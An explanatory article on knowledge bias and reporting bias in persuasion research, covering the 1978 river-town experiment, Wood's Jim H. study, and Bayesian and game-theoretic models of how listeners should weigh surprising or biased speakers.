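# Knowledge bias, reporting bias and the persuasiveness of unexpected positions

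## What are knowledge bias and reporting bias?

Knowledge bias and reporting bias are two reasons a listener may have for doubting a speaker. The terms come from a theory of persuasion that the social psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken developed in the 1970s. A listener who suspects knowledge bias believes that the speaker's background or information distorts their view of the facts. A listener who suspects reporting bias believes that the speaker is unwilling to say what they really think, for instance because they want to please an audience. The listener may be wrong in either case. The theory offers an explanation for why people often find a speaker more credible for taking an unexpected position, as when a politician disappoints a friendly crowd or an AI developer warns the public about the company's own technology.

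In 1978 the three psychologists published an experiment about a small town in the American West. Wood (1978) describes the set-up in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, a master's thesis that Eagly supervised. The town's main company had to change how it disposed of its waste. It could make major changes, which might put it in financial trouble, or gradual ones, which might pollute the local river beyond repair. The researchers worded the description so that participants started out with no leaning either way. A lawyer running for mayor then gave a campaign speech in favour of the major changes. He had earlier ties either to industry or to environmental interests, and he spoke either to company workers or to a mixed audience of environmentalists and business people who depended on tourism. The speech took the environmental side in every version, but his ties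 and audience affected how easily participants could have predicted that.

A candidate who is a lawyer with a history among environmentalists will probably favour strict controls, and listeners can attribute that position to his background without thinking he is lying. Participants in the 1978 study judged such a candidate sincere, but this helped him little because they thought his view of the situation was skewed. This kind of skew is called knowledge bias. It can also come from circumstances, as when a speaker has had access to only some of the information on an issue.

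A candidate who praises strict controls in front of environmentalists can win votes by it, so he might praise them whatever he believes. Participants saw a candidate who told his audience what it wanted to hear as insincere. This is reporting bias. Like knowledge bias, it has more than one source. Wood mentions extreme politeness, a trait that would affect what a speaker says to almost any audience. Knowledge bias distorts the opinion a speaker forms, while reporting bias distorts what he tells others about it. If the candidate had written his opinion in a private diary, the reporting bias would have disappeared but the knowledge bias would have remained. The experiment used the speaker's background for knowledge bias and his audience for reporting bias, which makes the distinction look like one between person and situation, but a personal trait such as politeness can also cause reporting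 bias.

Knowledge bias concerns whether a speaker is right about the matter, and reporting bias concerns whether they will say what they believe. The two correspond roughly to the older division of credibility into expertise and trustworthiness. *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* recounts that the Yale group of persuasion researchers had studied this division.

### Discounting and augmentation

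Both definitions are based on attribution theory, the study of how people explain their own and other people's behaviour. Making a statement is a behaviour, so a listener can ask what caused it. Wood lists three possible causes: the speaker's characteristics, the pressures of the situation, and the external reality the statement describes. The candidate may call for strict controls because he is an environmentalist, because his listeners are environmentalists, or because the river really is in danger. Only the third cause gives listeners a reason to change their minds about the river.

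Hovland and Weiss (1951) had already mentioned the hypothesis that people who distrust a communicator's motives discount his position at first. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken's theory rests on two general rules about how people divide credit among causes, which the psychologist Harold Kelley proposed around 1970.

Under the first rule, the discounting principle, people trust one explanation of an event less when another plausible explanation is present. When the candidate addresses environmentalists, either the hope of votes or the danger to the river would be enough to explain the speech, and the listener can't tell which was the reason. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001) restate the theory in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, writing that an expected position leaves it unclear whether the speaker holds it because it is true or because there is something to gain. Discounting removes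 most of the support that the speech would otherwise have lent the position, though it does not make the position false. A course text from Lumen Learning gives the example of an expert witness paid by one side's lawyers, whose testimony may carry little weight even if the witness's knowledge is excellent.

The second rule, the augmentation principle, is that people trust an explanation more when the event happened despite something that should have prevented it. *When discounting fails* (Rosenfield and Stephan, 1977) separates facilitative causes, which make a behaviour more likely, from inhibitory causes, which make it less likely. A facilitative cause makes people less confident in other explanations, while an inhibitory cause makes them more confident in whatever overcame it. Suppose the candidate used to work with industry and is speaking to the company's own workers. His past and his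 audience both push him towards the gradual course. If he calls for the strict one anyway, something must have outweighed both pressures, most obviously the state of the river. In a similar example from Petty and colleagues, a politician defends stricter environmental laws in front of factory owners, and people infer that the merits of the case were stronger than the wish for votes.

A small calculation shows that discounting is sound reasoning and not just cynicism. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the facts favour strict controls and, independently, a 50% chance that the audience wants to hear a speech supporting them. Suppose also that the speaker will give the speech if either is true, and not otherwise. Before the speech, the four possible combinations are equally likely. The speech rules out the one in which neither is true. The facts favour strict controls in two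 of the remaining three, so the listener's confidence that they do rises from one half to two thirds. If the listener then learns that the hall is full of environmentalists, who want to hear the speech, two combinations remain. The facts favour strict controls in one of them, so the listener's confidence falls back to one half. If the listener instead learns that the audience did not want to hear the speech, only the facts can explain it, and the listener can be certain that they favour strict controls.

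Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining away, augmentation, and the assumption of independence*, study this pattern under its modern name, "explaining away", using a made-up fever that several kinds of mosquito can transmit. If a patient with the fever is found to have a bite from one infected kind, a bite from another kind becomes less probable. If the test for the first kind is negative, a bite from another becomes more probable. They call this second inference, from the absence of a rival cause, "augmentation". Kelley's augmentation also requires a force on the other side, so the listener can also infer something about the strength of the facts, which had to outweigh the candidate's interest in saying the opposite.

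Two qualifications from the same paper also apply to speakers. First, people do reason this way, but not always reliably, and earlier studies often found that they adjust their beliefs by less than the calculation requires. Second, the calculation assumes that the causes are independent. If two kinds of mosquito nearly always bite together, a bite from one makes a bite from the other more likely, and the discounting can shrink or reverse. Something similar could be true of a candidate who became an environmentalist because he had seen what was happening to the river. His background would then be partly a result of the facts, and a listener who dismissed his speech because of that background would be ignoring evidence.

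### From expectancy to opinion

The theory describes a sequence of judgments. Before the speech, the listener uses what they know about the candidate's background and audience to form an expectancy, a prediction of the position he will take. The speech then confirms or disconfirms the expectancy. Next, the listener works out why the candidate took that position, this time considering his background and audience as possible explanations. The listener uses that inference to judge whether the candidate is biased, and this judgment determines how far the listener moves towards his position.

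The speech in the river town was always for strict controls, so the two backgrounds and the two audiences give four cases.

| Candidate's background | Speaks to company workers | Speaks to environmentalists |
|---|---|---|
| Ties to industry | Neither background nor audience explains the speech. Listeners credit the facts and judge him sincere and unbiased. | The audience explains the speech. Listeners suspect reporting bias and judge him insincere. |
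| Ties to environmentalists | The background explains the speech. Listeners suspect knowledge bias and judge him sincere but mistaken or one-sided. | Background and audience both explain the speech. Listeners can suspect both biases and have least reason to credit the facts. |

In the two mixed cases, the candidate does something unexpected but, on this theory, still doesn't get the full benefit. When the environmentalist speaks to the company's workers, they have little reason to doubt that he means what he says, but his history still explains his opinion. When the former industry man speaks to environmentalists, his past no longer explains the speech, but the prospect of applause does. Each bias needs its own rebuttal, because a speaker's willingness to annoy an audience doesn't show that he understands the river.

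In her thesis, Wood tested the later steps of this causal chain with new material. She gave 288 students an interview in which a fictitious student, Jim H., argued for or against restricting pornography on campus. Some students had first read his views on freedom of speech, which suggested which position he would take; a control group had not. The students rated how much his earlier views and the factual evidence had each influenced his position, and how biased he seemed. Wood also measured how far their own opinions moved. When Jim H. took the unexpected position, neither inference about what had influenced him predicted opinion change directly. The inferences predicted how biased he seemed, and perceived bias in turn predicted opinion change, as the theory requires. In the control group, the inferences did not predict perceived bias.

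These links are fairly weak, however, so a listener can conclude that a speaker was responding to the evidence and still barely change their opinion. In the unexpected cases, the students' explanations accounted for 10% of the variation in how biased Jim H. seemed. Perceived bias and memory for his arguments together accounted for 21% of the variation in opinion change. Wood observed that whether the position met or defeated expectations had a large effect on how students explained it, a smaller effect on perceived bias and the smallest effect on opinion.

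### When the facts are the only explanation left

Listeners can give the facts more credit only if they have not already decided how much the facts deserve. Rosenfield and Stephan discovered this difficulty by accident. In their first experiment, 120 students read a description of a man called Bob and of an encounter group's attitude to open hostility, then watched a videotape in which Bob insulted another member of the group and almost yelled at him. By Kelley's rules, students should have found Bob's own aggressiveness a less convincing explanation when the group unanimously approved of hostility than when only a bare majority did. Instead, information about each cause changed only the weight that students gave to that cause. In a second experiment, students received information about only one cause. Based on both results, Rosenfield and Stephan suggested that discounting and augmentation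 may occur only for causes about which the observer has no prior information.

If they are right, the river town scenario favoured the theory. Participants had no opinion on the river before they read about it, so a surprising speech could easily raise their estimate of the danger. A resident who had argued about the river for ten years might be surprised by the speech but not change their estimate.

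Wood was also concerned that listeners who find a speaker's position unacceptable may refuse to believe that reality could have led anyone to it, and look for some other cause. To test this, her experiment included moderate and extreme versions of Jim H.'s position, always opposed to the student's own, and she found no difference between them. She interpreted this result cautiously because the students did not consider the topic important, and people who know they are in an experiment may weigh a message more objectively than they would elsewhere.

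The worry is about the theory's main assumption. Wood states openly that when a position fits neither the speaker's characteristics nor the situation, the only plausible reason for taking it is that the speaker is responding to a compelling reality. But the candidate might have other reasons. He might criticize the company in front of its workers to impress voters who will read about it in the next day's newspaper, or he might have quarrelled with the industry that used to employ him. A listener who knows only his former ties and the people in the hall would not see either motive.

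The formula that Cruz and colleagues use allows for such unlisted causes. It gives the probability of an effect as 1 − (1 − λ)(1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…, where each v is the probability that one of the causes present would produce the effect alone. The "leakage" term, λ, is the probability that the effect occurs when every listed cause is absent. In the earlier calculation λ was zero, which is why the listener became certain when the audience was hostile. If there is a one in five chance that some unlisted motive would have produced the speech anyway, the same listener's confidence rises only to five sixths. If the chance is one in two, it rises to two thirds, and if the motive was bound to produce the speech, it stays at one half and the listener has learned nothing about the river. Eagly, Wood and Chaiken in effect set λ at zero, because they treat the facts as the only plausible cause left once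 the listener has ruled out the known biases.

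## What did the original experiments find?

Experiments on unexpected positions began before the theory that explains them. Wood lists nine publications, the earliest from 1942, on speakers whose position did not fit their character or situation. These speakers generally seemed more honest and impartial than speakers who took the expected position, and they were more persuasive. Later studies measured each step of the process separately.

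### The experiments before 1978

Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams published the best-known of the early studies in 1966, asking how a speaker with little prestige could become convincing. Participants read arguments about the power of the courts from either a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, which he had an obvious motive to want, but he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. Textbooks still use the example, including Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion*, which cites the criminal who wanted stronger law enforcement to show that people trust a speaker with nothing to gain.

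The criminal's plea for stronger courts was both unexpected and against his interest, since he might have to face those courts himself. Petty and colleagues point out that unexpectedness and self-sacrifice went together in the later studies too, so it's unclear which produced the effect in those studies. Participants may also have treated the criminal as an expert, since he presumably knew more than most people about what deters criminals.

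A year later, Judson Mills and Jerald Jellison avoided this last problem by keeping the speaker the same and changing only his audience. Participants read a politician's speech in favour of much higher licence fees for trucks. Some believed he had given it to truck drivers, who would be hurt by the increase, and others believed he had given it to railway workers, who would welcome it. Readers agreed with the speech more when they thought the truck drivers had heard it. In later terminology, a speech to railway workers would confirm an expectation of reporting bias, and a speech to truck drivers would disconfirm it.

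Mills's later work shows that an audience can affect a speaker's credibility in other ways. In 1968, he and Jellison found that students agreed more with a speech when they thought a musician had given it to music students, or an engineer to engineering students, than when the speaker and audience came from different fields. Mills and Jellison reasoned that people expect a speaker to be more sincere with an audience like himself. *Effect on opinion change of the communicator's liking for the audience* (Mills, 1971) tested a broader version of the idea on 128 college women. They read a speech by a professional writer arguing that every student should receive a broad, general education. The introduction said that he had addressed either business or engineering students, and that he had always admired one group and never cared for the other.

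The women agreed more with the writer when he had spoken to students he admired. On a scale from −30 to +30, their average agreement was 9.4 when he liked his audience and about 6.2 when he disliked it. The difference only just reached statistical significance. It also does not quite fit a simple account of reporting bias, in which a speaker who dislikes his audience might seem more believable because he has less reason to please them. Readers may use what they know about an audience to judge both whether the speaker wanted its approval and whether he cared enough about its members to be frank.

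Mills assumed that the second judgment explained his result, but the women rated the writer as equally earnest, frank and sincere in all conditions. Mills suggested that the questions were poorly suited to the purpose because they were about what the writer was like in general, not how sincere he had been in that speech. Mills kept his explanation because he found it hard to explain the difference in agreement otherwise.

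Mills's experiment changed persuasion without changing perceived sincerity, but Gary Koeske and William Crano had found the reverse pattern in 1968. They paired statements with speakers who would or would not be expected to make them, and compared these speakers with a control speaker about whom readers had no expectations. According to Wood, a speaker who made an expected statement was slightly less credible than the control speaker but just as persuasive. If listeners first judge the speaker and then use that judgment to decide what to believe, persuasion and judgments of the speaker should usually change together.

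Eagly and Chaiken's 1975 experiment was the first of the group's studies to use attribution theory. People expect an attractive speaker to say pleasant things, so an attractive speaker with an unwelcome message is surprising. Eagly and Chaiken gave undergraduates messages about the future incidence of venereal disease and the job market they would enter, and varied both the speaker's attractiveness and how welcome the message was. Attractive speakers were more persuasive than unattractive ones when the message was unwelcome, but the two were about equally persuasive when it was welcome.

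This pattern is hard to explain by attractiveness alone, which should have helped with both kinds of message. It does fit the theory if attractive speakers have a general advantage and surprise also makes a speaker more persuasive. The attractive speaker would then benefit from both effects when the news is bad, but when the news is good, the unattractive speaker is the surprising one, which may cancel the attractive speaker's advantage. This explanation requires the two effects to be about the same size, and the experiment did not measure them separately.

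Wood acknowledges that researchers did not always find the effects they predicted, citing as examples Koeske and Crano and a 1975 study of presidential campaign speakers by McPeek and Gross. She suggests that the researchers may have failed to create the expectations they intended, because few of them asked participants what position they thought the speaker would take. This criticism is reasonable, but it also applies to the successful studies. Nobody can be sure that surprise produced their results if the expectations weren't measured. Few of the studies asked participants why they thought the speaker had taken the position, which left the most important part of the explanation untested.

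### The river town

Eagly, Wood and Chaiken tried to fill both gaps by giving 355 undergraduates the story of the river town. They varied the lawyer's ties and his audience separately, so they could compare the two biases using the same speech.

Both kinds of surprise made the speech more persuasive. The lawyer changed participants' opinions more, and seemed less biased, when his former ties were to industry rather than to environmental interests. He was also more persuasive when he spoke to the company's workers rather than to people who wanted a clean river. But only the lawyer who pleased his audience seemed insincere and manipulative, so a single credibility rating would not have shown the difference between the two biases.

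The participants' explanations of the speech supported only part of the theory. They thought the lawyer's background was an important influence when the speech fitted it, and they thought the same of the audience's opinion. But their ratings of the importance of "facts" did not depend on whether the speech was expected. This is a serious gap, because the theory depends on those ratings differing between expected and unexpected speeches.

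Wood blames the wording of the question. In her thesis, she asked about "factual evidence" instead of "facts", and this time found the predicted difference. She may be right, since the lawyer's wish to be mayor is also a fact, and a participant could have had it in mind when answering. But she also changed the speaker and the topic, so comparing the two studies doesn't show which change mattered.

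Another weakness of the 1978 experiment is that the lawyer always argued for the environmental side, so whenever his background made his speech unexpected, he had ties to industry. Participants might have believed him for some reason other than surprise. For example, someone who had worked with industry might know whether the company could afford the changes, so his support would be good evidence that it could. The audience raises a similar problem, because a candidate who supports strict controls in front of worried workers may seem brave, which may make people more willing to follow him.

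The researchers could have tested these alternatives by giving half of the participants a speech in favor of the gradual course, which would have made the man with industrial ties the predictable speaker. If his advantage came from his knowledge of business, he should still have been more persuasive than the environmentalist. If it came from surprise, the environmentalist should have been more persuasive.

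### Jim H. argues both sides

Wood used this kind of reversal in her thesis. She recruited 487 women who were taking psychology courses and asked for their opinions on restricting pornography on campus. She excluded 120 who were neutral, because she wanted every participant to read an interview that opposed the participant's own view. Of the rest, 288 read both interviews with Jim H., the fictitious student, and 79 read only about his background and predicted what he would say about pornography.

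Jim H. had one of two backgrounds. In one version he was a Unitarian who supported abortion, had written about free speech for a journalism course, and opposed censorship. In the other he was a Catholic who opposed abortion, had written about free speech for a religious studies course, and thought that some principles were more important than freedom of speech. A control group read nothing about his background. Each version of Jim argued for restrictions to some students and against them to others, so his position was expected in some cases and unexpected in others. If students found the Unitarian more knowledgeable, he would have had that advantage whichever side he argued, so it would not have biased the comparison between expected and unexpected positions.

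The arguments on the two sides were also similar. In both versions, Jim gave three arguments for his position and one against it. He cited Scandinavian figures on sex crimes after pornography became legal, which showed a fall when he opposed restrictions and a rise when he supported them.

This time participants' expectations were clear. On a 15-point scale of likelihood, the 79 students who made predictions rated positions that fitted Jim's background 12.0 on average, and positions that contradicted it 4.1.

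The design has a less obvious problem. Because Jim always disagreed with the student who was reading, he was surprising only when his background suggested he would agree with her. A student who wanted restrictions, for instance, would be surprised to find the Catholic Jim arguing against them. She might have listened to him because he seemed to share her values, rather than because he surprised her. Wood replies that the 79 students who had not read Jim's arguments had similar impressions of him in all conditions, except for a slight tendency to see the Unitarian as more open-minded. But there were only about ten of these students in each group, so the check could easily have missed a moderate difference.

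The effect of surprise was clearest in the students' explanations. Those who read an expected position thought that Jim's views on free speech had influenced him more, while those who read an unexpected one thought that factual evidence had. Students who read an unexpected position gave evidence more weight than the control group did, as augmentation predicts. Those who read an expected position gave it about the same weight as the control group, although discounting predicts that they would give it less.

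The ratings of Jim himself were less consistent. Students saw him as less biased when his position was unexpected than when it was expected. Compared with the control group's ratings, he seemed slightly less biased when his position was unexpected, though the difference fell short of the usual standard of significance, and no more biased when it was expected. But when students rated his objectivity, he scored below the control group when his position was expected and about the same as it when his position was unexpected. Whether a speaker gains from taking an unexpected position or loses from taking an expected one seems to depend on what listeners are asked to rate. Students found Jim equally sincere in all versions, as the theory predicts when listeners suspect only a knowledge bias.

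However, students thought Jim was less consistent when his position was surprising. They also guessed that his private opinion was nearer the middle of the scale than when his position fitted his past. Although they thought the evidence had moved him, they seem to have combined what he said with what they already knew about him, and concluded that his real view was milder than his stated one.

### How much did opinions change?

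The effect on the students' own opinions was the weakest. Wood compared the expected, unexpected and control groups with an F test, which divides the variation between groups by the variation within them and gives a value of around 1 when the groups do not really differ. The result was F(2, 276) = 2.57. If surprise had no effect, a value at least this large would occur about 8% of the time, which is above the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance.

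Wood called the effect marginal. She added in a footnote that it would be significant on a one-tailed test, which she thought appropriate because earlier research had indicated the direction. This is generous, since an F test on three groups has no direction. When she compared the groups in pairs, the expected and unexpected groups differed from each other, but neither differed from the control group. She reports this difference backwards in one sentence of her results section, with more change after the expected position, but her footnote and discussion both make clear that the unexpected position was more persuasive.

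We can also estimate the size of the effect from the F value. Multiplying it by its first number of degrees of freedom gives 5.14, and 5.14 / (5.14 + 276) is about 0.018. Whether Jim's position was expected therefore accounted for just under 2% of the variation in opinion change, setting aside the effects of the other experimental conditions. With about 96 students in each group, the average difference between the expected and unexpected groups can't have been larger than about a third of a standard deviation. If we picked one student at random from each group, the one who had read the unexpected position would have moved further towards Jim's view at most about 59% of the time. The advantage Jim gained from surprise would be hard to notice without a large group of listeners.

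Among students who had all read an unexpected position, perceived bias and memory for Jim's arguments explained 21% of the differences in opinion change. Some of these students thought Jim was much fairer than others did, and they changed their opinions more. The 21% is consistent with the much smaller figure above because it doesn't measure how far surprise moved the average student.

Wood calculated these shares with a path analysis, a series of regressions that follow the order of the steps in the theory. She ran it separately for each group.

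| What students read | Variation in perceived bias explained by their causal inferences | Variation in opinion change explained by perceived bias and recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected position | 10% | 21% |
| Expected position | 14% | 10% |
| No background information (control) | No significant effect | 13% |

A path coefficient is the number of standard deviations one measure changes when the measure before it rises by one standard deviation and the other predictors stay the same. In the group that read an unexpected position, the coefficient was 0.24 from belief in the influence of factual evidence to seeing Jim as unbiased, 0.40 from seeing him as unbiased to opinion change, and 0.32 from remembering his arguments to opinion change. Seeing him as unbiased was negatively linked to remembering his arguments (−0.21).

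We can find how much a belief in the influence of the evidence affected opinion by multiplying the coefficients along each route and adding the results. The route through perceived bias gives 0.24 × 0.40 = 0.096. The route that also passes through memory gives 0.24 × (−0.21) × 0.32, or about −0.016. The total is 0.08, so we would expect a student whose belief was one standard deviation above average to move only about a twelfth of a standard deviation further towards Jim's position. Each link is reasonably strong for a study of this kind, but the effect shrinks at every step because each measure also depends on many other things.

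The analysis can't establish the causal order the theory proposes. Students rated Jim's motives, his bias and their own opinions on the same questionnaire, after they had read everything. A student who found his arguments convincing might have decided afterwards that he must be unbiased and that the evidence must have persuaded him too, which would produce much the same coefficients. But Wood varied whether the position was expected, so the differences between the groups are better evidence of causation than the correlations between ratings within each group.

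### Do listeners remember a surprising speaker's arguments?

In line with the negative link with memory, students who read the unexpected position remembered fewer of Jim's arguments than the control group did. They also remembered somewhat fewer than students who read the expected position, although this difference was not quite significant. Wood thinks that once they had decided Jim had no reason to mislead them, they could accept his conclusion without studying his arguments. On this account, students who read an expected position still had several possible explanations for it, so they had more reason to look at the arguments. Later researchers studied this effect on message scrutiny directly by comparing strong arguments with weak ones.

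Eagly and Chaiken had found the opposite in 1975. Their participants remembered the most when the speaker took an unexpected position. Wood's explanation is that the topics in that study, venereal disease and jobs, mattered to undergraduates, who would need informed opinions on both. An apparently unbiased speaker gave them a reason to take the message seriously and remember it. Wood's own participants rated the importance of restricting pornography at 8.9 on a 15-point scale, close to the midpoint, so they had less reason to attend to the message.

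Chaiken (1980) supported part of this explanation in two experiments on how people use information about a speaker. Readers who felt involved in the topic responded to the number of arguments in the message, and the speaker's likeability made no difference to them. Less involved readers relied more on likeability. This fits Wood's view that people use shortcuts when little is at stake. But likeability is not the same as surprise, so the result does not show that involved readers would ignore a speaker who argued against his own interest. The 1975 participants had involving topics and still responded to who was speaking.

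Wood and Eagly returned to both processes in *Stages in the Analysis of Persuasive Messages* (1981), which examines how causal attributions and message comprehension each contribute to persuasion. Unexpected positions were again more persuasive. Lumen Learning cites this study alongside the 1978 experiment as evidence that people discount speakers who argue in their own interest. This summary is fair to the theory but emphasizes the penalty for predictable speakers. In Wood's thesis, the clearest change was that students gave the evidence more credit when the speaker was unpredictable.

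### Students, low stakes and small effects

The direction of the effect is fairly well supported. Researchers found it with a criminal, a politician, a mayoral candidate and a student, on very different topics. Jim H. is a particularly useful case because he was not running for office and had no obvious interest to sacrifice. The other speakers might have impressed people by arguing against their own interests, but with Jim the contradiction between his background and his position seems to have been enough.

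The size of the effect is much less certain, and low stakes could have raised or lowered it. If people rely on impressions of the speaker mainly when they don't care about the topic, these experiments probably exaggerate how persuasive an unexpected position is in a dispute that matters to the listener. Wood's worry about positions that listeners find unacceptable would also matter more in such a dispute, because people who are deeply involved in an issue reject a wider range of opinions, according to the psychologists Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland's social judgment theory. But an involved listener who does trust the speaker may pay more attention to the arguments, as happened in 1975, and good arguments could then increase the effect.

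The samples are also narrow. All the participants in Wood's experiment and in Mills's 1971 experiment were women at American colleges, and the river town participants were undergraduates too. They read a few paragraphs about strangers that made each speaker's background and audience obvious. Outside a laboratory, listeners may not know who paid for a speech or who was in the room, and may already have an opinion of the speaker. Twenty-three of Wood's participants guessed that she was trying to persuade them, about half of them in the control group. She kept them in the analysis because earlier research had found no clear relation between such suspicion and opinion change.

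Wood's participants read the interviews for about ten minutes and gave their opinions immediately afterwards. If discounting fades with time, as in the hypothesis Hovland and Weiss mentioned, the predictable Jim's arguments might have become as persuasive as the surprising Jim's after a few weeks, once students had forgotten who made them.

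## How far should an unexpected position change a listener's mind?

Jim H.'s surprising position moved Wood's students only slightly further than his predictable one. They may have undervalued good evidence, or the evidence may have been weak. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, offers a way to judge. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the statement = odds before the statement × likelihood ratio

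The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.30 means odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio is the probability that the speaker would make the statement if the claim were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim were false. A ratio above 1 should raise the listener's confidence in the claim, and a ratio below 1 should lower it. A ratio of exactly 1 should leave it unchanged, because the speaker would have been just as likely to make the statement either way.

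### The river town in numbers

Suppose a resident of the river town thinks there is a 0.30 probability that the river is in danger. An environmentalist and an advocate for the industry have both investigated, and each will say either "danger" or "safe". The environmentalist says "danger" with probability 0.95 if the river is in danger and 0.80 if it is not. For the advocate, the probabilities are 0.40 and 0.05.

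| What the resident hears | Probability if the river is in danger | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Resident's new probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmentalist: "danger" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.34 |
| Environmentalist: "safe" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Advocate: "danger" | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8 | 0.77 |
| Advocate: "safe" | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.21 |

When the advocate says "danger", the resident multiplies 0.43 by 8 to get odds of about 3.43, or a probability of 3.43/4.43 = 0.77. The environmentalist's warning barely changes the resident's mind, even though the environmentalist is much more likely than the advocate to warn of a real danger.

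The advocate's warning raises the probability by 47 percentage points, while the advocate's reassurance lowers it by only 9. The resident expects the advocate to say "safe" about 85% of the time, so the rarer warning must change the probability more for the two possible new probabilities to average 0.30, weighted by how likely each is. If they did not average 0.30, the resident should have started with a different number.

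The more a listener expects a statement, the less it can raise a probability. The upper limit is the starting probability divided by the probability of hearing the statement. The resident had an 84.5% chance of hearing "danger" from the environmentalist, so that warning could never have raised the probability of danger above 0.30/0.845, or about 0.36. But a surprising statement can still be worthless as evidence. If the advocate said "danger" one time in twenty whatever the state of the river, the resident should ignore the warning, however surprising it was.

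### Where each bias enters

A speaker first forms a view and then decides what to say. Let *a* be the probability that the speaker perceives danger when the river is in danger, and *b* the probability that they perceive danger when it is not. Let *r* be the probability that they say "danger" if they perceive it, and *q* the probability that they say "danger" if they do not. Then:

P("danger" if the river is in danger) = *ar* + (1 − *a*)*q*

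P("danger" if it is not) = *br* + (1 − *b*)*q*

Knowledge bias affects *a* and *b*, and reporting bias affects *r* and *q*. Subtracting the second line from the first gives (*a* − *b*)(*r* − *q*). If either bracket is zero, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the statement should not change the listener's mind. The first bracket is zero when a speaker sees danger everywhere, even if they are perfectly honest. The second is zero when a speaker always says what the audience wants to hear, even if they are perfectly informed.

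The two biases can also produce identical numbers. The figures in the table fit an honest environmentalist who perceives danger 95% of the time when it exists and 80% of the time when it doesn't. They also fit one who knows the truth but says "danger" at those same rates. The resident should respond to both the same way, although the private diary of the one who knows the truth would be far more informative.

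The advocate's figures could come from someone who perceives danger 80% of the time when the river is dangerous and 10% of the time when it is safe, admits to half of the dangers they perceive, and never invents one. The likelihood ratio of a warning is then (0.80 × 0.5)/(0.10 × 0.5) = 8. The 0.5 cancels out, so the ratio would still be 8 if the advocate admitted to only a tenth of the dangers they perceived. The resident would hear warnings less often, and "safe" would lower the probability of danger only to 0.28.

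A speaker's reluctance makes a warning stronger evidence only if the reluctance suppresses false warnings more than true ones. This qualifies the augmentation principle, because listeners also need to ask whether a speaker who did not believe the warning could have given it despite the same reluctance.

Wood's students may have been right not to change their minds more. If they thought Jim H. was sincere but no better placed than they were to know how pornography affects crime, *a* and *b* would be close together, and even a very surprising opinion from him should have had little effect. Wood did not ask for these probabilities, so her results don't show whether the students changed their minds too little.

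### Why consult a biased adviser?

If an industry advocate's rare warnings are so informative, it can make sense to seek out biased advice. The political scientist Randall Calvert argued this in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), which models a rational decision maker who has to rely on imperfect advice. Such a person should sometimes consult sources that already lean their way, a practice called selective exposure, even if biased advice is no easier to get than any other kind.

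In the river example, suppose the resident will vote for strict controls only if the probability of danger is above one half. With an initial estimate of 0.30, they will vote against. The environmentalist can only move them to 0.34 or 0.10, so neither report will change their vote. The advocate can move them to 0.77, which would change it. Following the advocate reduces the resident's chance of voting the wrong way from 30% to 21.5%. A more cautious resident, who would support controls at any probability above 0.15, should consult the environmentalist instead, because only the environmentalist's "safe" could change that resident's vote.

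*When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applies the argument to foreign policy and claims that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to a proposal's harmful consequences in a way that a neutral adviser cannot. That claim is too strong as a general rule. If the industry advocate had the same perceptions but always reported them frankly, the resident would vote wrongly only 13% of the time.

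Biased advice has an advantage mainly when advisers reduce what they know to a simple recommendation. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, model this case with a policymaker considering a project whose unknown benefit is equally likely to be any value between −*t* and *t*. An adviser who knows the benefit has a personal leaning, *k*, and recommends the project if *k* plus the benefit is positive. The recommendation raises the policymaker's estimate of the benefit from zero to (*t* − *k*)/2, while advice against the project lowers it to −(*t* + *k*)/2.

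If *t* is 10, an enthusiast with a leaning of 6 raises the estimate by 2 when recommending the project and lowers it by 8 when opposing it. A sceptic with a leaning of −6 raises it by 8 when recommending the project and lowers it by 2 when opposing it. The policymaker's best adviser has the same leaning as the policymaker, because that adviser recommends the project in exactly the cases where the policymaker would want to go ahead.

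An adviser's bias can also affect how hard they work. In *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2007), advisers want the same outcome as the decision maker but start with different opinions about the facts. An adviser who disagrees more has a stronger incentive to gather information but reveals less of it. Even so, the decision maker should choose someone with at least a slightly different opinion. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) finds that a leader may do better to exclude a loyal adviser, because this can keep a better-informed but more biased one truthful.

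### Cheap talk and costly signals

The river calculation treats the speakers' habits as fixed. But speakers choose words for their effect, and listeners make allowances for this. Game theorists therefore try to derive what speakers will say from what they want. They call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker loses nothing by making it.

*Strategic Information Transmission*, by Crawford and Sobel (1982), introduced the standard model of cheap talk, in which an informed sender advises a receiver whose decision affects them both. In every equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing strategy alone, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls into. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, by Kono and Kandori (2021), corrected errors in part of the proof and confirmed this result.

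Suppose an official knows exactly how dangerous the river is on a scale from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The residents want their response to match the danger, but the official wants it to be 0.1 higher. If the residents believed exact numbers, the official would exaggerate. But they can believe the official about whether the danger is below or above 0.3. They would respond to "low" with 0.15 and to "high" with 0.65, the middle of each range. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the official wants a response of 0.4, which is halfway between the two. Below that danger level, the official prefers the response to "low", and above it, the response to "high", so the official has no reason to lie.

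The official is biased towards alarm, so "low" goes against the bias. It is the more precise statement, because it narrows the danger to a range of 0.3, while "high" leaves a range of 0.7. However, the cutoff is 0.5 minus twice the bias, so it falls to zero when the official wants a response 0.25 higher than the residents do. At that bias or above, the residents can learn nothing from the official's words. A strong bias can make an admission more informative if the speaker sometimes makes one, but it can also remove any reason to make one.

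Neutral speakers can have this problem too, according to *Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003), which models mediators in international disputes. A mediator who only wants peace has a reason to tell each side that the other will fight unless it gets a concession, whether or not that is true. Each side will believe this warning only from a mediator who shares its interests and would have told it if the other side were bluffing.

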